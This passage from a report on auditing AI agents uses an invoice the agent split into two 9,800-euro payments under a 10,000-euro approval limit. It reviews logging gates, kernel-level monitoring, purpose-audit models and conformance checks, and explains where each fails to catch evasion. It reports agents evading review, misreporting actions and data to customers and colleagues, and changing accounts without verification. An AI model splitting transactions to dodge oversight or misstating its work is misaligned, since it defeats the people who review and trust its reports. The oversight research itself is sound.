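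A log could pass all of these tests without showing that the action was proper. The log entries for the two payments of 9,800 euros might be signed, anchored and matched to the bank statement, and the finance director could still object to the payments. Ojewale and colleagues say that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not what caused them.

### Is this kind of logging practical?

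Nian and colleagues argue that it is, using results from a tool that two of them helped build. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts a gate between the model's tool call and its execution. The gate extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns associated with known attacks or sensitive data, and checks the call against the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides. It signs a record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain.

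The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Users would hardly notice this delay, since models usually take 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The measured delays exclude the time a person needs to approve a held call.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but the researchers had built the set from documented techniques, the kind that the gate's patterns look for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. Yuan and colleagues accept that the gate may miss those, and it cannot stop calls that bypass the software it is attached to. It raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. At that rate, an agent that made 200 harmless calls would trigger two or three false alarms.

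The record is the more important result for an auditor. The gate logs the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, with approvals as separate events. For the invoice run, this would show the amounts and payees that a hash conceals, but not the full chain of people and agents behind each payment. The gate might not have stopped the split either, since a limit on single payments would allow two payments of 9,800 euros.

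Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited a deployed system from start to finish, and that their evidence, including the evidence that current agents fall short, comes from their own tools. They cite a scan of the code of six open-source projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept the model's output without checking it.

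These findings can reveal weaknesses that may make a log less trustworthy. If an attacker can use an unchecked argument to run commands on the machine that stores the log, the log is at risk too. But the number of security findings does not measure auditability, because it does not show whether a project keeps a log or how complete that log is. SWE-agent was one of the six projects, yet Dai and colleagues discovered its missing replies only by comparing its records with an outside ledger.

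The 617 findings in the six projects may include many false positives. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and then classified 615 of them as likely false positives. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but only 134 of their findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

### Watching the agent from outside

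AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues' monitoring tool, could provide a second record without relying on the agent framework. It uses eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the core of an operating system. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, where it can read the agent's exchanges with the model as plain text. Another records system events, and a filter keeps only those from the agent and the programs it starts.

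AgentSight should therefore capture the kind of replies that SWE-agent failed to log. In three programming tasks, each repeated three times, AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, and by 2.9% on average. It is independent of the agent framework but still depends on the company that runs the computer.

The model traffic, which Zheng and colleagues call the "intent stream", contains instructions and model output but may not include the workflow's intent. In the invoice run, it might contain "clear today's invoices" and the 10,000-euro limit, while the system events show a connection to the bank. Neither would include the finance director's reason for the limit unless someone had put it in the prompt.

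AgentSight uses a second language model to check whether the actions fit the stated goal. In the staged attack described earlier, the mismatch was obvious. But paying an invoice in two parts fits the goal of paying invoices, and the second model would have to guess whether splitting the payment also fits the purpose of the limit. Zheng and colleagues tested such checks in case studies but report no error rate.

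### Rules that a program cannot check

Nian and colleagues' framework doesn't resolve this either, because it covers only structural rules. It doesn't cover a rule such as "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer," because someone has to judge what might identify a person in a particular message. They leave such rules as an open problem.

Intent often takes this second form. The finance director may have wanted someone to carefully review any large commitment to a supplier. Part of that intent can become a structural rule, such as requiring approval once the payments on one invoice total more than 10,000 euros. If the log had the right fields, a program could then find that the split payment broke this rule. But the director would have had to think of split payments in advance, and the new rule would not catch a supplier who sent two invoices for 9,800 euros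 each.

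## Why can the same log fit more than one purpose?

Even a complete and trustworthy log of the invoice run does not establish what the two payments were for. They may have been meant to pay the supplier on time, or to keep the bill from the person who should have reviewed it.

The same problem arises under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which lets hospital staff use a patient's records for treatment but not for gossip. An access log can look the same in both cases. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes a definition that auditors can use in calculations: an action is for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

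On this definition, purpose depends on the plan, not the result. A test that a doctor orders to reach a diagnosis is for treatment even if the test fails. An action taken only to save money is not for treatment, even if it happens to cure a patient.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, used a survey to compare this with ordinary usage. They described a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a policy that allows sharing only for treatment. When the plan was to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% of the 187 respondents they counted said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it, and 24% said the case worker had. The researchers accept that mentioning plans may have prompted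 people to think about them. The respondents were also given a description of the plan, which an auditor usually lacks.

### The doctor who refers patients to himself

In the main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a new way of analysing X-rays for bone damage. He X-rays a hospital patient and forwards the record to his own practice. He says he forwarded it to reach a diagnosis, but the referral also earns him money.

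To test his explanation, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions, such as "send the record"
- a transition function *t*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a reward function *r*, which scores how well an action in a given state serves the purpose
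- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A strategy *σ* assigns an action to every state. Its value in state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever state comes next:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

A strategy is optimal if no other has a higher value in any state. To test a different purpose, the auditor changes the reward function and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

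In the physician's case, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which works 80% of the time. For the purpose of treatment, a diagnosis scores 12 and everything else scores zero. The discount factor is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis and reduces its value to 10.8, so no optimal plan for treatment includes sending it first. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and not sending it is worth nothing, so the optimal plan includes sending it.

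Discounting penalises a pointless action before the diagnosis but not after it. A physician who has finished with a patient could still send the record without lowering his score, so his strategy would still count as optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore ban redundant actions. They add a "stop" action worth zero, and reject an optimal strategy if another optimal one takes the same actions but sometimes stops sooner.

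An action can pass this test without being necessary. If the physician could use either a specialist or an MRI scan to reach a diagnosis, neither is necessary. But whichever he chooses is for diagnosis, because without it the rest of his actions would not have produced a diagnosis.

### What the audit can prove

The auditor then compares two sets of behaviours (sequences of states and actions). One set contains every behaviour that could have produced the log. The other contains every behaviour that could result from an optimal, non-redundant plan for the allowed purpose. If the sets have no behaviour in common, the physician was not planning for that purpose alone, but if they overlap, he may have been.

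Suppose the physician X-rayed two patients, sent each patient's record in a referral and then made a diagnosis. The first patient's X-ray was clear, so the referral was a needless delay and a violation. The second patient's X-ray was unclear, so the referral was consistent with treatment. A log that lists only actions would be the same for both patients, so an auditor could not use it to show a violation in either case.

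Even for the unclear X-ray, profit remains a possible motive. Tschantz and colleagues give each referral a profit score of 9 and conclude that exactly the same strategy is optimal for treatment and for profit. This is wrong by their own definitions. A physician who wanted only that reward would also refer patients with clear X-rays, and he would stop after sending the record because the diagnosis earns him nothing. The example works if the practice collects its fee only when he makes the diagnosis, because all three actions for the unclear X-ray are then optimal for both purposes. He can then plausibly deny the profit motive, and the log can't be used to disprove his denial.

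A better audit would examine many cases. A physician interested only in profit would refer every patient, while one interested only in treatment would refer about one in ten. An auditor could not tell them apart from a single unclear X-ray, but could probably do so from a hundred cases.

What the comparison proves depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | No behaviour consistent with the log fits the named purpose | Some behaviour does |
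|---|---|---|
| "Only for treatment" | Violation | Undetermined |
| "Not for profit" | Compliance | Undetermined |

An auditor can therefore prove that someone broke an "only for" rule but not that they obeyed it. With a "not for" rule, the auditor can prove that someone obeyed it but not that they broke it. Tschantz and colleagues recommend that auditors of a "not for" rule focus on logs that fit the forbidden purpose but not an allowed one.

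They are not very troubled that compliance with an "only for" rule is practically impossible to prove. Someone whose actions all fit the allowed purpose is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for the patient with the unclear X-ray, who needed the test whatever the motive. A finance director has more reason to care, because an agent that split this bill to avoid review may split the next one too, when no deadline justifies it.

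### The invoice as a calculation

Suppose paying the supplier late costs 400 euros and splitting the payment costs 10 euros in bank fees. The innocent purpose is to pay on time at the lowest cost, and its score is the late charge avoided minus any fees. The suspect purpose is to get the invoice paid without review, and its score is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The suspect purpose has to include getting the invoice paid, because an agent that did nothing would also avoid review. Discounting does not matter because everything happens in one afternoon.

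| Action | Paying on time, approver away | Paying on time, approver present | Paying without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and pay late with approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one approved payment today | Impossible | 400 | 0 |
| Make two payments of 9,800 euros today | 390 | 390 | 1 |

When the approver is away, splitting the payment is the best plan for both purposes. When the approver is present, a single approved payment is 10 euros better than splitting it, so the split no longer fits the innocent purpose but still fits the purpose of avoiding review.

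The log shows "read, match, pay, pay" in both situations. The verdict depends on whether an approver was available, and the log formats compared earlier have no field for that. A calendar or staff rota might show it. In the case described, the approver was away, so the agent's purpose stays undetermined. But if a deputy could have approved the payment that afternoon, the auditor should use the "approver present" column.

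The verdict also depends on the costs. If the late charge had been 5 euros, waiting would have been cheaper than splitting even with the approver away. The verdict depends too on the value of the review itself, which is harder to establish. If the director valued a second look at a large bill at *w* euros, waiting would score *w* and splitting would still score 390, so splitting would be the best plan only if *w* were below 390. Nobody wrote *w* down, although it is a large part of what the director meant by the limit. An auditor who leaves it out of the model in effect assumes that the review was worth nothing.

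### Many goals, one behaviour

Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, and if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal.

These two cases are not a problem for an auditor. Doubling the rewards does not change the purpose, and under the all-zero function, the ban on redundant actions leaves stopping immediately as the only plan. Problems arise when different purposes have the same best plan, such as paying on time and avoiding review while the approver is away.

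Some researchers estimate how likely each goal is instead of asking which goals are possible. Tschantz and colleagues cite work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum that uses a similar planning model to find the most likely explanation for a series of actions. This method also cannot distinguish the two purposes if both would certainly have led to the split. An auditor who put the chance that the agent was avoiding review at 5% before reading the log should still put it at 5% afterward.

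If the approver were present, the same log would help distinguish the two purposes. Suppose an agent trying to pay on time would split the bill by mistake in 2% of such runs, while one avoiding review would always split it. A split bill would then raise the odds that the agent was avoiding review from 5:95 to 5:1.9, a probability of about 72%.

More logs therefore help only if the circumstances vary. Another thousand runs with the approver away would not help identify the agent's purpose, but a few with the approver present could help a great deal. A company could also run its agent in a test copy of the workflow with an approver available. This would provide evidence of what the agent tends to do, but only indirect evidence about the run under audit.

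### Do real agents plan like this?

The audit rule assumes that whoever is being audited finds an optimal plan. People often don't, and Tschantz and colleagues concede that their model holds them to an unrealistically high standard. Under an "only for" rule, an honest person who plans badly may look guilty. Tschantz and colleagues reply in their 2011 report that such a false alarm at least shows where the person could plan better. Under a "not for" rule, the audit can miss a violation, because someone may pursue the forbidden purpose badly enough to escape notice. For those cases, they suggest extra scrutiny of actions that are not optimal for any allowed purpose but do advance the forbidden one.

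AI agents are not optimal planners either. An agent that failed to check the calendar might split a bill even though the approver was available. The calculation would then report a violation, although the agent's goal was only to pay on time. The 2012 algorithm also rejects any log in which the agent takes different actions in the same state. A language model's output is often partly random, so an agent built on one could fail that check without having changed its goal.

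*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, the 2013 paper that extends the theory, describes more carefully what a failed audit means. The agent may have pursued another purpose, used information it should not have used, worked from a different model of its environment, or planned badly. The paper treats each of these as worth investigating. It seems right to treat a "violation" by an AI agent the same way, as a finding that needs an explanation and not yet as proof of a bad purpose.

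A second difficulty is that people and agents often serve several purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington, which has promised to reimburse his travel. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he can't drive to both in time, so he flies to both. The conference's auditor could object that he would have driven if he hadn't had the business meeting, and his employer could object that flying to Washington doesn't help him attend a meeting in New York.

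One possible test is whether the traveler would still have taken each flight if he had ignored one of the two events. He would not, so each flight counts as being for both events, and the conference might have to pay for his flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues find this counterintuitive and leave the problem open. They suggest that the Washington flight was for the lecture, under the constraint that he still had to reach the meeting. The intent of a workflow is often a goal with a similar constraint, such as paying suppliers on time provided that someone reviews the large bills.

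Purposes are easier to handle when someone considers them one after another. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. Suppose Yahoo renames its games site for marketing reasons, then tells all users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues count the message as customer service because marketing played no part in the decision to send it. An auditor could draw that distinction only with a separate record of each decision.

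### Who builds the model?

The auditor also has to know what else the agent could have done, how likely each outcome was and how much each was worth. This is a lot of work even for a small case. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a physician who can read patients' records in a regional database or study general medical literature. When the model tracked the last two actions, it had 1,088 states and an audit took 1.3 to 27 seconds on a laptop. With three actions, it had 16,250 states and an audit took 4 to 70 minutes. The researchers say that usable tools for organisations with complex policies will require further research.

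The model may be more useful for writing rules than for judging individual logs. Under the model, if the chance of seeing a particular patient was 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record was allowed only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could turn this into an instruction to read a record only when there is a reason to expect the patient. A company could likewise work through its payment cases in advance and forbid agents to split an invoice while anyone who can approve it is available. Checking a log against a written rule is easier than judging it with the model.

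Tschantz and colleagues also see deniable motives as a reason for conflict-of-interest rules. They write that many hospitals would forbid physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion. Such a rule will block some useful referrals, but nobody has to work out a physician's motive for making one. The rule suggested earlier, which applies the approval limit to the total paid on an invoice, would work in the same way, though it would make some payments late.

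### When the question is what information the agent used

Some rules restrict how information is used, and use is harder to observe than an action. Tschantz and colleagues describe an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. Its database returns gender as part of a larger record, so the access log cannot show whether the network used the gender field.

The network has three advertisements. The first scores 9 with women and 3 with men, the second scores 7 with everyone, and the third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. A network that uses gender can score 9 every time. A network that ignores gender and expects equal numbers of women and men would average 6 with the first or third advertisement and 7 with the second, so it should show everyone the second. The auditor computes this by treating records that differ only in gender as the same observation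 and finding the best plan. If the network shows a woman the first advertisement, its behaviour doesn't fit its promise to ignore gender.

The paper's strict definition of compliance requires the network to ignore gender when choosing its plan. The weaker one requires only that its actions match a plan that ignores gender. An auditor who sees only behaviour can check only the weaker definition, which the network can meet while still using gender. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally effective versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice matches an optimal plan, so the network passes. Tschantz and colleagues reply that using gender this way does nothing for marketing, so it must serve some other purpose. They add that an auditor may be able to detect it by comparing how the network treats different visitors.

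An agent that pays suppliers can raise the same problem. When it looks up a supplier's account number, it may receive the whole supplier record, including a field that company policy bars from payment decisions. A full log would show that the field was in the prompt, but to show that the agent used it, an auditor would have to find payments that make sense only with that information.

An auditor with enough authority could demand the model the audited party used to plan, and check whether the party's actions fit it. For an AI agent, this may mean asking for its reasons, which are a separate kind of evidence and have their own problems.

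### Leaving the undecided part to people

A program can still narrow down what a person has to judge. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm called "reduce" that checks a policy against a log. It treats each basic condition in the policy as true, false or unknown, removes what the log settles, and returns the rest as a "residual policy". When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual. Garg and colleagues prove that every run finishes, that the residual contains only conditions the log left unknown, and that any extension of the log satisfies the residual exactly when it satisfies the original policy.

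Suppose the company's policy lets an agent split an invoice only if the total is at most 10,000 euros, or a person approved the payment, or no approver was available and the purpose was to pay on time. The audit would then go as follows:

1. The records show a total of 19,600 euros, and a complete list of approvals has no entry for this invoice. The first two conditions are false. The residual is "no approver was available, and the purpose was to pay on time".
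2. The auditor adds the staff calendar. If an approver was available, the policy is violated and nobody has to judge the purpose. If none was, the residual is "the purpose was to pay on time".
3. A person has to decide whether that is true.

This is more useful than marking the rule undecidable, because the residual identifies the missing evidence. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a survey of this research by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, gives three reasons why a condition may be unknown: a log is unavailable, the event lies in the future, or the condition is subjective. The calendar fills a gap of the first kind. Purposes and beliefs are subjective, and the algorithm leaves them to human auditors. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, and a program cannot tell from a record of the disclosure whether the hospital suspected one.

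Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. People would have to judge a larger share of the conditions in the other 43. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the published version of the work, reports that the algorithm was fast enough for practical use, though the test logs were simulated.

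The 2011 report assumes that senders label each message with a purpose, such as "surgery". The program reads the label, so a person has to decide only whether surgery counts as treatment. This saves work but relies on senders to label messages honestly. If the accounts agent could fill in its own purpose field, it might write "on-time payment" in either case.

Human auditors can't examine every residual condition in a large organisation. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns from earlier audits how many cases to inspect, given the audit budget and the losses from undetected violations.

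## How is a log checked against a written account of the workflow?

Few companies will model everything an agent might have planned. It takes less work to write down how the workflow should run and compare the log with that account. The account may be a diagram of the permitted steps, which a program can replay the log against. It may also be the instructions the agent already has, in which case a language model usually does the comparing. Both methods find violations that checking only the result would miss, but they depend on how well someone wrote down the workflow's purpose.

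### Treating the process as the purpose

Ordinary access control relies on people to state their purpose truthfully. A hospital system can check that cardiologists may read records for treatment, but the cardiologist states the purpose, and often nobody checks afterwards whether it was true. Auditors could hardly do so by hand. In *Purpose Control* (2011), Petković, Prandi and Zannone cite the Geneva University Hospitals, where staff opened more than 20,000 records a day.

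This approach defines a purpose as the process an organisation follows to achieve it, so an access is for treatment if it fits into a valid run of the treatment process. Unlike the planning account of purpose, this does not require the auditor to work out the best plan, because the hospital has already set out the steps.

In their invented hospital, a general practitioner examines the patient and then either makes a diagnosis or refers her to a cardiologist. The cardiologist examines her, orders scans or lab tests if necessary, and makes a diagnosis. The general practitioner then prescribes treatment and discharges her. Each log entry gives the user, the user's role, the action, the record, the task, a case number, the time, and whether the action succeeded. A program replays the entries for one case at a time:

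1. It starts at the beginning of the process and lists the tasks that could come first.
2. It takes the next log entry. If the entry belongs to a task already under way, the position in the process stays the same. If the entry starts a task that could come next, the program moves to the new position.
3. If the log leaves several positions possible, the program keeps them all. After the cardiologist orders a scan, for instance, lab tests may or may not be on order as well.
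4. If no position allows the entry, the program reports an infringement. If it reaches the end of the log, the run fits so far, and the check resumes when new entries arrive.

The example log has two treatment cases for a patient called Jane. In the first, her general practitioner fails to reach a diagnosis, examines her again and refers her to a cardiologist. The cardiologist orders a scan and makes a diagnosis, and Jane leaves with a prescription about a month after her first visit. This case fits the written process, which includes a route for failed diagnoses.

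The second case has a single entry, in which the same cardiologist reads Jane's record. A cardiologist should see a patient only after a referral, and this case has none, so the program reports an infringement. The surrounding entries suggest that he was recruiting for a clinical trial and opened a series of records under new treatment case numbers. If he had given the trial as his purpose, the system would have shown him only patients who had consented to research, and Jane had not.

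The infringement establishes only that the reading was not part of a recorded run of the treatment process, which is a narrower finding than that explanation. Petković and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor may depart from procedure in an emergency, and that some steps, such as a second opinion by telephone, are never logged. In the invoice workflow, the log would have the same gap whether the approver had agreed by telephone or had never heard of the invoice.

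Petković and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and that it accepts a log exactly when the process could have produced it. The proof assumes that every loop in the process contains at least one event that the system records. It covers only the comparison, so the diagram could still be wrong, as could the task and case labels in the log, which either the software or the user supplies.

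A dishonest user might try to imitate a valid run. This is difficult in the hospital because the process assigns tasks to different roles, so the cardiologist would need accomplices. He could also reuse the number of Jane's genuine case, but only while he had a legitimate reason to be reading her record. Dividing tasks between roles gives less protection when AI agents do the work, because one accounts agent may read, match and pay an invoice by itself, producing the whole expected sequence. Requiring a step that only a person can take, such as approval, would restore some of the protection.

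The method also cannot distinguish purposes within a single step. In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt likewise identify purposes with business processes, to audit compliance with the EU's data protection law. They give the example of an online shop whose marketing process lets staff send any message to every customer. A member of staff could use it to announce a delivery strike, advertise a cat food dispenser or ask for votes, and the sequence of steps would be the same each time. They propose adding a step in which a manager approves the text. This makes the process easier to audit because the program only has to find the approval, while the manager judges what the message is for.

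### Finding the closest permitted run

Replay gives a yes or a no. An auditor usually also wants to know how a run departed from the process, and *conformance checking*, a branch of research on business processes, offers a way to find out. The most common technique is alignment, which searches for the permitted run that is closest to the log and lists the differences. Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Linking Data and Process Perspectives for Conformance Analysis*, define three kinds of "move":

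- a synchronous move, where a log entry matches a step in the process model
- a log move, where the log has an entry that the model does not allow at that point
- a model move, where the model requires a step that the log lacks

*Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) uses a purchasing process as its example. The company creates an order and sends it, receives the goods and the invoice in either order, and then pays. In one logged case, the company paid at 17:00 and recorded the arrival of the goods at 17:30. Aligning this case with the closest permitted run takes two moves, which can be chosen in two equally good ways. Either the goods receipt is missing before the payment and extra after it, or the payment is extra before the goods receipt and missing after it. The alignment therefore shows that the two events are in the wrong order, but not whether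 the company paid too early or the warehouse recorded the delivery too late.

A log can also pass one kind of check and fail another. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a doctor who sells patients' records to a marketing company and hides this by opening the records under the label "consultation", an activity that permits reading them. The access passes a check of data permissions, but the alignment has a log move, because a consultation must follow a request and nobody made one. Conversely, a receptionist who reads a celebrity's medical history while admitting the patient is carrying out the expected activity, but admission does not permit access to that history. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore link each data operation to the step in which it took place. An agent's tool calls need to be linked to steps in the same way, since an agent may perform "match invoice" at the right time but read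 the payroll during that step.

*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to AI agents by treating each tool call as a typed event, tied to the thing it acts on and the context of the run. Its opening example has two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs have identical prompts and final answers but different traces, so checking only the answers would not distinguish them.

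### Scoring the invoice run

Auditors can turn an alignment into a score called fitness. By default, as *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) explains, a match costs 0 and a log move or model move costs 1. The score compares the cheapest alignment with the worst case, in which no log entry matches anything and every step of the shortest permitted run is missing:

fitness = 1 − cost / (log length + length of the shortest permitted run)

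*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation, and PM4Py, a widely available software library for analysing business processes, uses it. A score of 1 means the log fits the process model perfectly.

The log of the invoice run has four entries: read, match, pay, pay. Its score depends on which process model the company has written.

| Process model | Shortest permitted run | Differences in the log | Fitness |
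|---|---|---|---|
| One payment, amounts ignored | Read, match, pay | Extra payment | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
| One payment, with approval if the invoice total exceeds 10,000 euros | Read, match, approve, pay | Missing approval, extra payment | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |
| Instalments allowed, with the limit applied to each payment | Read, match, pay | None | 1 |
| Instalments allowed, with approval if the invoice total exceeds 10,000 euros | Read, match, approve, pay | Missing approval | 1 − 1/8 = 0.88 |

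All four models are reasonable ways to write down a policy that an agent may pay up to 10,000 euros without approval. The agent did the same thing in every row, but the score ranges from 0.75 to a perfect 1, so an auditor's report of the score is of little use without the process model. Two of the models refer to the invoice total, and if the log doesn't include that total, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the approval rule.

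The scores are also a poor guide to how serious a deviation is. In the last row, the agent skipped the one step the finance director cares about, and the run scores 0.88. The run in the first row scores 0.86 because the agent made an extra payment in a process that has no approval step. The problem is worse in long runs. If an agent completed 200 steps correctly but skipped one approval, its fitness would be 1 − 1/401, or about 0.998.

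Rafiei and colleagues note that skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters, and that assigning different costs can reflect this. Suppose a missing approval costs 10 and everything else still costs 1. In the last row, the worst case is then 4 for the log entries plus 13 for the missing steps, and fitness falls from 0.88 to 1 − 10/17, or 0.41. That is closer to what the director would think of the run, but only because someone has decided that an approval matters ten times as much as any other step. For judging one run, the list of differences is more useful than the score, because a director can act on a finding such as "approval missing".

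A company that has no process model could derive one from past logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) takes milliseconds to extract compact diagrams of agents' behaviour, and uses them to predict an agent's next step and to end failing runs early. But its method learns only from positive examples, so the diagrams describe what agents have done. If the accounts agent had split every large invoice for a year, the diagram would include the second payment as a normal step. Somebody who knows what the workflow is meant to do would have to remove it.

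### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

Process diagrams take work to write and maintain, and an agent that talks to customers may follow hundreds of different routes. But the agent's instructions already contain many rules in plain language. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that turns those instructions into a specification and checks traces against it.

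The first stage converts each trace into a common format that contains the agent's standing instructions, the definitions of its tools, and the messages in order, including tool calls and results. This lets AgentPex import traces from several kinds of software.

In the second stage, a language model extracts rules about the agent's messages and the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and limits on each call's arguments. It may extract only rules that are explicit in the instructions or tool definitions, not general good practice. It also predicts the sequence of tool calls for the particular task and the state in which the task should end.

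In the third stage, a language model acts as judge. Seven separate evaluators each compare the trace with one part of the specification or with the conversation itself. One of them, for example, checks that the arguments of tool calls come from the conversation and that the agent has not made them up. Each evaluator gives a score from 0 to 100. AgentPex then combines the scores:

overall score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

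The evaluators for message rules and the predicted plan are always critical. Because of the minimum, an agent that fails badly on one of those can't make up for it with good scores elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They generated 450 traces with three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) and kept the 424 for which the evaluators gave complete answers. A run gets full marks under the benchmark's own scoring if the database ends in the right state and the agent tells the customer the right things.

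In one airline task, a customer with seven reservations suspects that she has booked some flights by mistake. The agent looks up all seven, finds the clashes and, when she agrees, cancels two reservations. The benchmark gave this run full marks. AgentPex extracted 68 message rules and 36 ordering rules for the airline, and found three kinds of problem:

- The agent made four remarks that broke a rule against subjective comments, such as telling the customer that her itinerary now made more sense.
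- Four times, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid.
- It never looked up the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

The missing check is the most interesting of these for an auditor, since a tool can fail without reporting an error. Sharma and colleagues describe the check as a required step. But the requirement came from the plan that AgentPex predicted using a language model, and the rules they quote from the airline's instructions do not include it. The check may have been sensible, but an auditor should not report its omission as a breach of the airline's policy.

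Of 58 Claude runs with full marks, 48 (83%) had at least one procedural violation. The method also revealed differences between models that the benchmark scores did not show. All three models earned full marks in roughly 40% of their runs, but only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which it did seven times. These are older models, so the rates are not a guide to how current agents behave.

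For the invoice, AgentPex would probably extract a rule that any payment above 10,000 euros needs approval. Both payments would pass, because the ban on inferred rules would stop AgentPex from applying the limit to the invoice total unless the instructions mentioned the total. If the predicted plan included a request for approval, AgentPex would flag the run, but the plan might just be "read, match, pay". Whether AgentPex caught a violation of the director's unwritten intent would then depend on a language model's guess.

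### Successes that hid violations

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) take a similar approach in *Beyond Task Completion* but focus more on what the agent tells people. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four consistency checks and treats an agent's messages as claims that an auditor can check against the rest of the trace.

| Check | What it compares | A failure from the tests |
|---|---|---|
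| Policy compliance | Actions with the rules | An agent changed a flight's destination, which the airline forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules with the rules | An agent told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist |
| Execution consistency | Statements about actions with the actions | A customer agreed to a cancellation or transfer, and the agent never carried it out |
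| Data faithfulness | Statements about data with what the tools returned | An agent gave a departure time of 5 pm when the tool had returned 11 pm |

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task. They then recounted the successes, requiring each run to pass the four checks and two more: whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it had answered the customer's questions. They call a success that fails any of the six checks a "corrupt success".

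| Model | Retail: benchmark success | Retail: after the checks | Airline: benchmark success | Airline: after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved a hidden violation, depending on the model and the type of task. The checks also changed the ranking, moving Mistral from above Kimi to below it on retail tasks.

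Some of these violations would be serious in a real company. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member in its summary when it passed her to a human colleague. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database, but the colleague might have paid her compensation because of the summary. In another run, Mistral charged 209 dollars to a customer who had agreed to pay 69.

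Pass-or-fail checks treat these cases the same as a minor misstatement of policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk. The range of 27% to 78% is best read as the share of successes with at least one violation of any severity. The paper does not estimate the share with serious violations, which must be smaller.

The benchmark also has faults. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules do not allow. GPT-5 correctly refuses, then offers her a new booking for 186 dollars. The program playing the customer accepts and ends the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 cannot make the booking. The benchmark gives full marks because the database has not changed, and would have given zero if the proper booking had gone through. The judge marked GPT-5 down for not making the booking it had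 promised and also, fairly, for trying to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused.

The checks on statements could help with the invoice. An agent that split the bill but reported a single payment of 19,600 euros would fail the execution check, giving the auditor good reason to ask why. But an agent that openly reported two payments would pass all four checks if the written limit applied to each payment.

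### Can auditors rely on a language model's verdict?

A replay program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check how it reached that answer, but a language model may misread the trace or the rule. Both research teams therefore compared some of their judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

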